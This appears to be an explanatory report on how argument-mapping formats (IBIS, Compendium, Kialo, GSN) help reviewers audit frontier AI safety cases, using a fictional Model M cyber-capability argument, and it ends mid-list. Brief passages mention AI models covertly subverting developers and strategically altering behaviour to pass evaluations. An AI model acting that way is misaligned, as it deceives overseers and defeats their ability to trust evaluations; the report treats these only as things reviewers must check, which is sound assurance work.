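# Argument maps for reviewing AI safety cases

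## What a safety case reviewer has to do

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ("Assurance case" is the wider term for such arguments about any property, such as security.) Nuclear operators, railways and defence suppliers have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 researchers and companies have tried to apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. A reviewer other than the writer then has to decide whether the argument holds. This is hard because the document may be long and technical, and the weak point may be an assumption that nobody wrote down.

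An argument map is a diagram or indented list that presents claims as separate items and links them to show which support or oppose others. People map safety cases in the hope that seeing the argument laid out will help reviewers find faults sooner and miss fewer of them. Researchers can test this once they have established what reviewers do and defined "easier to audit".

### The parts of a safety case

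*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative sketch, the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope specifies the system, the setting and the conditions under which the case holds, for instance until further training passes a set limit. The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims, and the evidence supports those claims. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

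A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot write working malware". Evidence is something people can observe and check, such as test results, survey answers from experts, or records of how a company made a decision. An inference step is the reasoning that connects subclaims or evidence to the claim above them. If a model failed forty malware-writing tasks, those failures are evidence. The inference from them to "this model cannot write working malware" assumes that a model with the skill would have passed at least some of the tasks. Writers often leave out such assumptions because they find them obvious.

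Much of what frontier developers publish takes the looser form of a risk report, in which the developer argues, usually in prose, how large a given risk from its models is. A risk report can contain every part of a safety case, but the parts may be scattered, and the reviewer then has to work out what the argument is.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators began setting goals and leaving operators to argue that they had met them, instead of checking compliance with prescribed rules. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules lag behind a fast-changing technology. In Britain, safety cases then spread to offshore oil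 after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, to the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Aviation uses them too, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it acquires.

Safety cases have been used for sixty years, but there is surprisingly little evidence that they make anything safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them on face validity. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective. That is some evidence, but practitioners would have trouble noticing a flaw that everyone missed.

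The idea reached frontier AI in 2024, through the paper by Buhl and colleagues and an earlier one by Clymer and colleagues. That year the UK government's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety case "sketches", meaning detailed guesses at what the argument for a future system might look like. The institute noted that two companies had already mentioned the method in their policies. Anthropic wrote of "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind wrote of a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team is a group assigned to break something). By September 2026 OpenAI had gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

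The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI work treats a safety case as something a developer writes at the end to justify a release. In the older industries, engineers begin the case during design and update it until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it got through its test flights without crashing. Buhl and colleagues describe a case that grows with the system, but Feakins and colleagues find the treatment brief. If the developer starts writing only after testing, the reviewer gets the test results but little record of which hazards anyone considered beforehand.

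### Who reviews frontier AI safety cases

Inside a company, the usual proposal is for one group to write the safety case and another to attack it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the UK institute, describes a process in which a writer sends the case to a red team. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues thought this internal use was the most valuable for the time being. They also wrote that nobody yet knew how to write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI, so a reviewer should expect gaps even from an honest and competent author.

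Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and it will publish the findings of its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Anthropic says it cannot make all the relevant information public, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions.

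OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Apollo's part is the closest thing in these arrangements to the review of a safety case. Six people will spend four months on four claims about whether models could covertly work against the company:

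- training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers;
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

Apollo may publish information based on conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. The list is half of an argument map. It lacks the top claim and the inference step, which would show what follows if all four claims were true and whether that would be enough.

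Government institutes do less reviewing than their prominence might suggest. The UK institute tests frontier models, but its work on safety cases has mostly been research with AI companies and outside groups. In nuclear power, by contrast, an operator can't get its licence until the regulator approves its safety case.

Illinois will be the first US state to require an independent audit. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines "large" as having more than $500 million in annual revenue. It bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, and bars the developer from tying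 the auditor's pay to the findings. It also gives auditors the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking.

The Illinois audit checks compliance. The developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially met the law's requirements, which include following that framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards", and adds that New York dropped a similar audit clause from its law. So it seems a developer could pass the audit with a safety argument that does not work, provided it carried out the assessments its framework called for.

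The remaining source of auditors is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim for a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may be the evaluators already at work, since OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz, presents its four November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord.

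### An example: Model M

Suppose a developer wants to release Model M, a fictional language model, and argues in its risk report that the model gives a novice no meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. The developer gives three reasons: (a) the model failed the test tasks, each of which was part of the work an attacker would have to do; (b) testers drew out its full ability with the best prompts and tools they had, so the failures reflect its real limits; and (c) the tasks cover the routes to harm, so a model that fails them has no other way to help. The argument's hidden weakness is that the testers made far fewer attempts at each task than attackers would.

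If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries, that chance is less than 10% in ten attempts and more than 99% in five hundred. Testers who make only a few attempts could therefore honestly record nothing but failures for a model that a patient attacker would find useful. This mainly weakens (b), the claim that testers drew out the model's full ability, even though (b) doesn't mention attempts.

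Model M's case is an inability argument, which claims that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to take this form and later ones to need other arguments, as has happened for the strongest models in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold. According to OpenAI, a suitably equipped Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. A developer of such a model has to argue from safeguards or from the model's reliable good behaviour. Those arguments have more branches and less settled evidence, so a reviewer who struggles with Model M's case will struggle more with them.

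### The tasks in a review

A reviewer begins by finding the argument. This takes only a minute for Model M, but in a long risk report the top claim may appear in the summary, the subclaims in different chapters, and a crucial assumption in a note on scope. Two reviewers who piece these together differently will assess different arguments.

The reviewer next checks coverage, which is whether the branches together address the whole risk. For Model M, the reviewer asks whether a novice could do serious damage by a route that no test task represents, such as using the model's help to deceive a company's staff. Answering this takes outside knowledge of how attacks happen, because a missing route won't appear in the document. Coverage is harder to check for frontier models than for most systems, because people use them for open-ended purposes and, as Buhl and colleagues observe, assessing every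 risk scenario individually is virtually impossible.

To check an inference step, a reviewer assumes that everything below it is true and asks whether the claim above follows. For example, a reviewer may accept that Model M failed every task but doubt that this shows the model is of no use to a novice, who might need only a hint. Feakins and colleagues point to a similar gap in a published template for cyber safety cases, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

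A reviewer has to check whether and how strongly each piece of evidence would support its claim if accurate, and then whether it is accurate. For accuracy, Buhl and colleagues recommend selective verification, such as rerunning some of the capability tests. For Model M, a reviewer could count the attempts in the test logs, but without access to the logs could only ask how many there were. Models may also change their behaviour strategically to pass an evaluation, in which case a faithful rerun would reproduce the misleading result.

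Last, the reviewer judges the argument as a whole. Doubts that look tolerable at each step may add up to too much, or one branch may be strong enough that a weakness elsewhere hardly matters. The reviewer also has to ask whether the objective was right. "No meaningful help" is vague enough that a developer and a regulator could agree on all the facts about Model M and still disagree about whether to release it.

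A map should help reviewers most with finding the argument and isolating its steps, because it displays claims and the links between them. It is less likely to help with the evidence, because reviewers need the logs to count attempts however the developer lays out the argument. A map could help or hinder reviewers in checking coverage, since separate branches can prompt them to ask what is missing, but a tidy set of branches can also look complete when it isn't.

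### Measuring "easier to audit"

Reviewers may like a format without reviewing any better in it, so their opinion of it is weak evidence. Five measures come closer to the point:

- *Planted flaws found.* Real safety cases come without an answer key. In a planted-flaw test, experimenters put known errors into an argument and count how many the reviewers find. Model M's low number of attempts is a flaw of this kind.
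- *False alarms.* A reviewer who objects to every sentence will find every planted flaw. Experimenters therefore also need to count objections to sound steps, each of which costs the developer and the reviewer time.
- *Time taken.* This should include the time reviewers spend learning to read a notation and, in fairness, the time somebody spends drawing the map.
- *Agreement between reviewers.* If two competent people reach opposite verdicts on the same case, the verdict depends on who was hired. Agreement proves little alone, though, because reviewers can share a blind spot.
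- *Confidence that matches accuracy.* Of the judgements a reviewer makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out right. A format that raises confidence and leaves accuracy where it was has made the review worse, since a decision-maker will lean on it more heavily.

An experiment that reports only one of these measures is hard to interpret, because a gain on one can come with a loss on another. For example, reviews may be faster only because they are shallower. Tests with planted flaws are also limited, because experimenters can plant only flaws they have thought of, and a wrong statement is easier to insert and score than a missing branch. These tests therefore probably measure how well reviewers check inference steps better than they measure how well reviewers check coverage.

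## How issue maps work: IBIS, Compendium and Kialo

An issue map is an argument map organised around open questions. It shows the competing answers people have given to each question, and the points for and against each answer. The format may suit safety case review in one respect, because a reviewer's work consists largely of asking questions. But its inventors wanted to help groups make decisions, and a group can decide something without anyone establishing that it is true.

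### The IBIS grammar

Most issue maps follow IBIS, the Issue-Based Information System, which Kunz and Rittel introduced in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970) to support political decision-making. According to their abstract (available on CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*), three manual versions were on trial in government agencies and computer versions were in preparation. Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber argued that problems of social policy are "wicked", meaning that nobody can describe them definitively and no solution is simply correct or false.

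Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1996) explain the grammar in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, using kitchen design as an example. An issue is a question that people deliberate, such as where the sink should go. A position is a possible answer, such as "under the window". An argument supports or opposes a position. For example, the daylight is good under the window, but the pipes are on the other wall. The group resolves the issue by deciding which positions to accept.

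A position links to the issue it responds to, and an argument links to the position it supports or objects to. Issues can also link to each other, for instance when one is more general than another or replaces it. The Electronic Labyrinth's *IBIS*, an entry in an online guide to hypertext, also lists a link called "questions", which attaches a new issue to something already on the map. Someone who doubts the point about the pipes can ask what moving them would cost, and that question can then have its own positions and arguments. This link is the most useful part of the grammar for a reviewer, because it lets people record a doubt before they know whether it is justified.

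### From gIBIS to Compendium

*Facilitated hypertext for collective sensemaking* (Conklin, Selvin and colleagues, 2003) traces the software from gIBIS, a late-1980s program that displayed IBIS maps as diagrams, through the commercial product QuestMap to Compendium. The early developers assumed that designers would record their own issues and decisions during meetings if the software was easy enough to use. But many users found that splitting ideas into labelled items interrupted their thinking, and that the resulting structures were hard to change.

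Compendium adds several kinds of item to those in IBIS. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) describes decisions, notes, references that open a document or web page, and lists and maps that contain other items. The same item can appear in several maps, and correcting it in one corrects it in all of them. That would be useful in a safety case where several branches rest on one assumption, although Conklin and colleagues report that most QuestMap users never understood the feature. Users can also save a set of standard questions as a template for familiar kinds of problem. An archive page based on *Compendium* (Buckingham-Shum, 2007) describes the original program in the past tense, though a community version, CompendiumNG, dates from 2012.

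The developers dealt with the burden of recording by giving the job to a specialist. In dialogue mapping, a facilitator listens to a meeting, enters what people say as issues, positions and arguments on a shared screen, and checks the wording with them. Buckingham Shum and colleagues report that disagreements become less personal, and that participants get unhappy when the facilitator doesn't map their points. But according to a workshop report in Dr. Dobb's, the method slows a meeting down and the group may see the facilitator as disruptive. The facilitator also chooses what to leave out. One expert interviewed for *Lessons Learnt from Experts in Design Rationale Knowledge Capture* (Hall, Bermell-Garcia and colleagues, 2017) considered this an ethical decision. A reviewer who receives only the finished map cannot see those choices.

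### Kialo

Kialo is a debating website where people build a tree of claims together, and the tree has no questions in it. The creator of a discussion starts with a thesis, which is a statement, or with several competing theses. Participants add pros and cons under a thesis, then more under those. According to the guides for Kialo Edu, the version for schools, each claim should make a single argument (*Creating a Claim*) and directly support or refute the claim above it (*Tips for Students*).

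Participants then rate each claim's impact on the claim above it. Kialo Edu's *About Voting* asks them to consider both how true or persuasive the claim is and how relevant it is. A meter shows the resulting impact, and a separate gauge shows how many people have voted and is full at ten. An auditor would want separate ratings for truth and relevance, because problems with each need different fixes. If a test result gets a low rating, the voters may think that the test went wrong, or that it went fine but has little to do with the claim.

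Discussions can also have moderators. A participant with the "Suggester" role can only propose claims, and Kialo Edu's *Suggesting Claims* explains that other participants can't see a proposal until an administrator accepts it. This keeps a classroom debate orderly. In a safety review, the choice of administrator would matter a great deal, because a developer in that role could leave an awkward objection pending without the other reviewers knowing it existed.

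### Model M as an issue map

An IBIS map of the developer's argument for Model M, after a reviewer has added some questions, might look like this:

- Issue: Does Model M give a novice meaningful help with a serious cyberattack?
  - Position: No.
    - For: (a) The model failed the test tasks.
      - Issue: Could a novice get by with a hint, without the model completing a task?
        - (no position yet)
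    - For: (b) Testers drew out the model's full ability.
      - Issue: Did the testers make enough attempts at each task?
        - Position: Yes.
          - For: They used the best prompts and tools they had.
        - Position: No.
          - For: Attackers can make hundreds of attempts, which is often enough for a model that rarely succeeds.
    - For: (c) The tasks cover the routes to harm.
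      - Issue: Could the model help a novice deceive a company's staff?
        - (no position yet)
  - Position: Yes.
    - (no argument yet)

The question about attempts clearly belongs under (b), the claim it could undermine. The unanswered questions are also easy to see, whereas a reader of a prose report may not notice that the developer never addressed them.

Buckingham Shum and colleagues work through a similar example from computer security. An analyst tries to argue that a personnel system shows its data only to human resources staff. Nothing in the design establishes that the "users" are human resources staff, so the analyst adds a login and a permissions check. The assumptions that still rest on trust become part of the argument, where a reviewer can find them. The example was invented to demonstrate the tool, so it shows how an issue map can expose a gap but not how often that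 happens.

An issue map can include the question about attempts, but somebody has to think of asking it. A template could help. If a regulator required every claim based on failed tests to come with the question "How many attempts would a determined attacker make, and how many did the testers make?", the flaw in Model M's case would be hard to miss. A template would help less with flaws its writers hadn't foreseen.

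In Kialo, the developer's claim becomes the thesis, with (a), (b) and (c) as pros. A reviewer who has seen the logs can add a con under (b) stating that the testers made too few attempts. A reviewer who hasn't seen them has a question rather than a claim, and would have to ask it outside the tree, for example in a comment. Reviewers often start without this kind of information, so IBIS fits their work better.

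### What an auditor would miss

Neither format has a rule for when a claim is established. An IBIS group resolves an issue by choosing an answer, and Fischer and colleagues explain that Rittel thought there were no objective criteria for settling design disagreements. Compendium's decision item records what people decided, and Kialo's meter records what voters thought. That is reasonable for a wicked problem, and how much risk the public should bear from Model M may well be one. But whether the model can help a novice break into a company is a question of fact, and the reviewer needs to know what evidence would have been enough to answer it.

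The formats also can't show that several reasons work only together. Claims (a), (b) and (c) are all necessary. For example, if the tasks miss an important route to harm, failing them proves little. But on the map, the three claims look the same as three reasons that would each be sufficient alone. Suppose a reviewer gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. If any one of them would be enough, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one is true, which is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. A reader of the map can't tell which figure applies without reconstructing the reasoning, which the map was supposed to make unnecessary.

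Basic IBIS has no separate element for evidence either. "The model failed the test tasks" is a claim about logs that a reviewer could inspect, but IBIS has only arguments to put the logs in. Kunz and Rittel's abstract does list "questions of fact" among the elements, and a Compendium reference can link to the logs, but the link doesn't record what the logs are supposed to show or whether anybody has checked them. GSN and CAE, the notations that safety engineers use, have separate elements for evidence.

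By 1979, Raymond McCall, a design theorist and one of Fischer's co-authors, had found another gap in IBIS. It has no link to show that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another. Whether Model M's testers made enough attempts, for example, depends on which attackers the developer is worried about, since a criminal group will keep trying longer than a bored teenager. McCall also objected that IBIS leaves out questions nobody debates, such as "How many attempts did the testers make?" That question has a plain numerical answer, but Model M's case depends on it. McCall's own method, PHI (Procedural Hierarchy of Issues), counts every design question as an issue, debated or not. One issue "serves" another if its answer influences the other's, and these links connect all the issues to a single root question. An auditor could follow such a map more easily than the tangle of links that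 Fischer and colleagues describe as typical of IBIS.

A team could fix some of these problems inside Compendium by defining an icon for evidence and a link for reasons that work jointly. But the program wouldn't enforce the new rules. Buckingham Shum and colleagues explain that users can join any two items with any type of link, and that Compendium doesn't check a map's structure. It therefore wouldn't warn a reviewer about a claim with no evidence under it.

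### Why design teams stopped recording

IBIS did badly in its first decade of practical use. Between 1970 and 1980, the United Nations, the Commission of the European Communities, the West German parliament and two German federal offices all tried IBIS systems. According to Fischer and colleagues, none got past the pilot stage, because each in some way failed to support the work it was meant for. Fischer and colleagues were promoting PHI as the remedy, so they had some reason to dwell on the failures, but that doesn't easily explain why none of these generally well-funded projects lasted.

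PHI was also hard to keep using. In 1985 McCall taught two university design classes of about twenty students each and asked them to record their reasoning in PHI while they designed a shopping centre. They did so until they began drawing the buildings in detail, after which it was practically impossible to get them to continue. To check whether the teacher or the project was to blame, two other students documented a five-person group in a housing class taught by a well-known architect. They produced 175 pages, but their record also stopped soon after the drawing started, when the designers became unable or unwilling to explain what they were doing. These were small, informal trials with students, but the recording stopped when the designers were making their most concrete choices, and a safety reviewer would particularly want the reasons for those.

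Part of the burden of issue mapping is mental. Buckingham Shum and colleagues describe a study of software designers who were learning a related notation on paper. The designers had to separate ideas that came up together, decide what type each one was, give it a short name and link it to the rest, while also trying to solve the design problem. The benefit tends to go to somebody else. Hall and colleagues interviewed four experts, one from each of four mapping tools. One of them said that "when things get busy, the first thing that goes is documentation". The experts' main advice was that a map has to immediately help the people making it, because few will do the work for an unknown future reader.

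Some users did keep using these tools and methods. The developers of an early PHI program hired a physician to test it full-time, and in 11 weeks the physician built an issue base on health policy equal to 500 single-spaced pages. In an industrial trial of IBIS, published in 1991, participants recorded more than 2,300 requirements and design decisions in plain indented text, without gIBIS's graphics. Conklin and colleagues call the trial a limited success. CogNexus Institute reports nine years of continuous use of QuestMap and dialogue mapping. At Rolls-Royce, the DRed tool became one of the key design systems, and trained engineers made the maps without a facilitator.

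Fischer and colleagues point out that the physician's product was the issue base, whereas for designers the map was extra work on top of the design. The writer of a safety case is closer to the physician, since the writer has to deliver the argument. The engineers who train and test the model are closer to the students, and the writer depends on them for the reasons behind the choices. A regulator could change the engineers' incentives by refusing approval without a map. But the expert who complained about busy teams conceded only that people will document "if they have to", and saw little benefit in it for them, so a compulsory map might well contain little detail.

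There is much less evidence on whether these maps catch errors. Conklin and colleagues cite a 1994 survey that found the evidence for such tools' usability or usefulness was weak compared with the effort put into building them. *Design rationale* (2008) concluded that many, if not most, research projects on recording reasons for design decisions had received little or no empirical evaluation. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, who had seen Compendium used on more than 100 projects, described the evidence from the field as "often anecdotal". None of the field reports here compares the number of faults found by teams that mapped and teams that didn't.

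One expert told Hall and colleagues in an interview that a record of design reasons leaves out the obvious, and that what counts as obvious depends on how much the people involved know. This saves design teams time, but it should worry a safety reviewer, because an assumption that seemed too obvious to write down may be the one that fails.

### What Kialo's debates look like

Researchers have studied Kialo mostly as data for computer models of argument, so they know more about the shape of its debates than about their quality. *GraphNLI* (2022), a paper on predicting whether one comment supports or attacks another, used 1,560 discussions, nearly all of those on the site in January 2020. The discussions had a mean of 204 arguments and a median of 68, so a few very large debates raise the mean. *Who has the last word?* (2019) analysed 1,511 argument trees and found that in the vast majority,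 between 40% and 60% of the links were supporting.

This balance is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that people do argue against claims. But the ratio of pros to cons means little for a safety case, because one correct objection can defeat ten true reasons, and an argument with no objections may be sound or may have had no critics. *GraphNLI* also credits Kialo's strict moderation with making each contribution a self-contained argument that includes its reasoning. That would make a review easier to read, but a self-contained argument can still be wrong or repeat a point made elsewhere in the tree.

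Impact ratings on Kialo are unevenly spread across claims. *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact* (2020) collected 47,219 claims on 741 controversial topics, with 241,884 votes. The average was about five votes per claim, but only 19,512 claims (41%) had three or more. A safety case on Kialo could therefore have some claims that many people had rated and others that almost nobody had.

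The ratings also lean upwards. Medium impact was the most common vote in that collection, and voters chose the two highest levels more often than the two lowest. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) used labels derived from the same collection, and counted 58% of its 7,386 labelled claims as impactful and 22% as not impactful. Voters may be generous, or they may mostly vote on claims they like. Moderators may also have already removed the weak claims, in which case the high ratings would be deserved. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, because Kialo's topics are controversial and have no answer key to compare the ratings with.

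## How GSN and CAE lay out a safety argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), two notations popular with safety engineers, can show that several reasons are sufficient only when taken together, which an issue map can't. They also have a separate place for evidence, which the basic issue map lacks. In each notation, the author starts with a top claim and breaks it into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence. This makes the argument much easier to find. But explaining an inference step is optional in both notations, so a map can look complete and still leave out the reasoning a reviewer most needs to check.

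### The items and links in GSN

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six kinds of item, plus a marker for unfinished parts. The examples here come from an imaginary safety case for a train's brakes.

| Item | Shape | Content | Example |
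|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | Every identified brake hazard is under control |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how subgoals support a goal | Argument over each identified hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Results of the wet-rail tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A reference or statement needed to interpret a goal or strategy | Hazard list, issue 4 |
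| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement deliberately left without support | Drivers have had the standard training |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for including a goal or using a strategy | The rail regulator accepts this method |
| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond | A sign that the author has not argued for this goal or strategy | (attached to the item) |

Two kinds of link join the items. A "supported by" link has a solid arrowhead and runs from a goal to its strategies, subgoals or solutions, or from a strategy to subgoals. An "in context of" link has a hollow arrowhead and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Links must not form a loop, so a goal can't end up supporting itself.

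An author who places several subgoals under a goal in GSN asserts that together they are enough to support it. This removes the ambiguity in Model M's issue map, because the diagram now shows that the conclusion needs (a), (b) and (c) together. But a finished GSN diagram can't show that either of two lines of argument for a goal would be enough alone, because the Safety-Critical Systems Club treats both as required.

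A strategy only describes an inference step. The author could delete it and link the goal directly to its subgoals without changing what the argument claims. The Safety-Critical Systems Club therefore warns against "load-bearing" strategies, which contain their own claims. For example, "Argument from tests that cover every hazard" includes a claim about coverage, but because that claim isn't in a goal, the author doesn't have to support it with subgoals or evidence.

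Contexts and assumptions apply to everything beneath the item they are attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that item. One assumption near the top can therefore affect dozens of claims, and a reviewer working on a lower branch may not see it.

### Model M in GSN

Here is the developer's argument for Model M in GSN, written as structured prose (labelled, indented text) instead of a diagram:

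- **Goal G1:** Model M gives a novice no meaningful help with a serious cyberattack.
  - **Context C1:** "Meaningful help" means enough help to complete a step of an attack that the novice could not complete alone.
  - **Strategy S1:** Argument from the model's failure on tasks that represent the steps of an attack.
    - **Assumption A1:** A novice cannot complete a step using only hints from the model.
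    - **Goal G2:** (a) The model failed the test tasks.
      - **Solution Sn1:** Test logs.
    - **Goal G3:** (b) The testers drew out the model's full ability.
      - **Context C2:** Test protocol.
      - **Solution Sn2:** Report on the testers' prompts and tools.
    - **Goal G4:** (c) The tasks cover the routes to harm. *(Undeveloped)*

A reviewer can now easily see that the developer has assumed hints are useless to a novice and hasn't yet argued that the tasks cover every route.

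The hidden weakness, the low number of attempts, is harder to find. A reader could notice it at the link between G3 and Sn2, where the developer asserts that a report on prompts and tools is enough to show that the testers drew out the model's full ability. A reader who asks what else "full ability" depends on may think of the number of attempts. The weakness would be easier to see if the developer had split G3 into two subgoals, one about prompts and tools and one stating that the testers tried each task as often as an attacker would, because the second subgoal would have no evidence to support it.

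But GSN doesn't require that split. Without it, the number of attempts appears only in documents that the map names. A reader could count the attempts in the logs behind Sn1, but Sn1 is there to support the claim that the model failed, which is true. The number is even easier to miss in the test protocol, because a reader may take a context item for background.

### What a context item means

Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, showed that experienced GSN users could disagree about what a context item does. He took an example from the standard of the time, in which the goal is that a control system is acceptably safe and a context item reads only "Control System Definition". He considered three readings:

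- The author claims that the system in use matches the definition. A reviewer has to check this, because the conclusion may fail if it is false.
- The author is identifying which system the goal is about. This is neither true nor false, so there is nothing to check.
- The author is pointing to a document that contains more detail. The effect on the argument is unclear, since a reader could look up anything in it.

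A fourth reading came from discussion with Tim Kelly, whose 1998 doctoral thesis was one of the first specifications of GSN. On this reading, the lower goals inherit the reader's clearer understanding of the term, not the contents of the document.

The standard ruled out the first reading, because authors were not supposed to use context to support a claim. But assured safety arguments, a method Graydon had helped develop, relied on something close to that reading. In that method, an author could give a hazard list as context and then argue over each hazard on it. The argument worked only if the list was complete, so the context item functioned as a claim.

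Graydon describes how this could cause reviewers to miss a hazard. Two reviewers divide a large argument between them. The first thinks the hazard list only explains a term, so doesn't check that it is complete. The second, working further down the argument, takes it as a claim that the list is complete and assumes somebody has checked it. Both readings are reasonable, so the mistake could happen without either reviewer being careless. The example is hypothetical, and Graydon doesn't trace any accident to such a mix-up.

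For Model M, the choice of reading changes what G3 means. Suppose the test protocol allows ten attempts at each task. If C2 defines what the developer means by "full ability", G3 means that the testers drew out whatever the model can do in ten attempts. That may be true, but it is too weak to support G1. If C2 is instead a claim that the protocol was good enough to reveal everything an attacker could get from the model, G3 is strong enough to support G1, but it is false. A reader who switches between the two readings without noticing can accept both G3 and the inference from G3 to G1.

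Graydon proposed limiting context to explaining terms. Each item would take the form "term: explanation", and a reviewer would judge the argument as if the explanation had replaced the term. C2 would have to read something like "full ability: what the model can do in ten attempts at each task under the test protocol", which would make the weakness obvious. Anything that needs checking would become a goal or another suitable item. For example, in a reworked argument for an insulin pump, Graydon added a goal stating that the hazard log contains all credible hazards.

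Graydon thought the restriction was worth the wordier diagrams it produces. The 2021 standard did not adopt it, so a context item can still be either a reference or a statement. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says that a contextual statement makes an assertion, but it still tells writers not to use context as support.

### Kelly's stages of review

The standard also includes a review process that Kelly published in 2007. It has four stages, and each needs more effort and expertise than the one before:

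1. *Comprehension.* The reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence.
2. *Well-formedness.* The reviewer looks for structural errors, such as circular reasoning, claims without support, and evidence that has no clear role.
3. *Expressive sufficiency.* The reviewer asks whether the author has explained enough for a reader to understand the argument fully. A term may need a definition, or a step may need a strategy.
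4. *Criticism and defeat.* The reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough to establish the conclusion.

Following the stages in order can prevent wasted work. A reviewer who can't tell how a branch connects to the top claim gains little by judging the branch's strength. An argument may also look weak at the fourth stage only because its author explained it badly, which is a third-stage problem.

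GSN helps most with the first two stages. The Safety-Critical Systems Club reports that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover an argument, and expects comprehension to take minimal effort when the author has used GSN. Software can automate some of the second-stage checks, which Compendium did not do. A program could confirm that Model M's map contains no circular reasoning and that every goal has support or an undeveloped marker, but it would find nothing wrong with G3.

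The notation helps only partly with the third stage. A reviewer can easily see that a step has no strategy, but strategies are optional, so the step may be obvious or nobody may have thought about it. At the fourth stage, the map helps a reviewer see where to ask questions, but not how to answer them. The club's suggested questions include whether the evidence covers the whole claim, whether apparently separate strands share a flaw, and how easily a small change in the evidence would overturn the conclusion. For Model M, the last question would expose the problem, because a few more attempts at a task could turn a failure into a success.

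The club's fourth stage also tests relevance. Its example of a subtle failure, which applies well to frontier AI, is that test evidence from an earlier version of some software may not support a claim about a later one. If Model M's developer trained it further after the tests, the logs would come from a slightly different model, but the map would look the same.

The standard then adds a fifth step, auditing the evidence. The reviewer confirms that each item exists, that it supports the claim as stated, and that competent people produced and checked it. The reviewer also looks for facts that the author left out, and here the layout of the argument is little help. (GSN has an extension, called "dialectic", for drawing objections once somebody has thought of them.)

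*What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?*, a short introduction from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, states that companies using GSN understand their arguments better and agree on them sooner. It gives no figures, and the club maintains the notation. Even if this is true, faster agreement doesn't always help a review, since people can also agree quickly on a bad argument.

### The same argument in text

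Nothing in GSN's logic depends on the shapes. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations* (2008), took a GSN example and rewrote it in five text formats. Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, admitted to struggling with the diagrams himself. The formats were:

- ordinary prose;
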